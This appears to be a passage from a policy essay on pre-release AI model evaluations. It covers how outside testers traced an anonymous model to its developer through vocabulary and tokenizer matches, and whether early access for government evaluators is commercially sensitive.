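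SiliconANGLE describes a more systematic investigation of Ox Alpha, which appeared that August. The project compared it with known models on nine measures. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched on six, including all four adjusted token counts, while no other company's best candidate matched more than two of those four. TinyFish, a technology site, adds that an error trace pointed to Z.ai's servers and that all 95 vocabulary checks matched. The project's author warned that such matches prove two models share infrastructure, not that they are the same model. Some testers suspected that Ox Alpha came from Xiaomi instead.

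These investigators mostly wanted to identify the model's developer, which an official evaluator already knows. But they used much of the same evidence that an evaluator would see, and the developers had chosen to expose it to thousands of strangers. This makes it hard to argue that a tokenizer or a training cutoff is too sensitive for a government institute to observe a week or two before release. This argument is weaker for models that a developer considers dangerous, since the developer decides which models to expose this way.

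### When early access is worth more

A few weeks' notice can be valuable even if everything later becomes public. A rival that learned of a large improvement could bring forward its launch or change its prices. Investors could profit too, especially once a developer's shares are publicly traded. Gizmodo's article on Claude Fable 5, *How Much Does It (Really) Cost to Use Claude Fable*, described Anthropic as moving towards a historic stock-market listing.

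The UK institute's reaction shows that an early result can be surprising. When it published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, about two weeks after launch, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. OpenAI had announced the model's "Critical" cyber rating at launch, so the institute had only a few days' head start on the most important finding.

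Some models also don't reach the general public soon after testing. Anthropic has offered certain Mythos models only to selected organisations, and Gizmodo calls the public Fable 5 a "dialed-down version" of Mythos. An evaluator's results on a restricted model could therefore stay informative for much longer than results on a model that is soon released to everyone. Customers of the public version might still be able to infer the restricted model's tokenizer and training cutoff, if the two versions share them.

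A body that tests many models can also learn more by combining the results than from each test alone. AISI expects to try its hardest network on models from other companies, which would let it compare their progress under the same conditions before the public can. If a developer confidentially told AISI the size of one model, AISI could use that figure to calibrate a knowledge quiz for the developer's later models. This could help because Smith and colleagues found that size predicts recall better within a model family than across families.

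Deleting the transcripts after each test would limit the damage from a leak, but it would not prevent these comparisons, which need only the scores. The institute has to keep the scores to measure how quickly dangerous abilities are growing.
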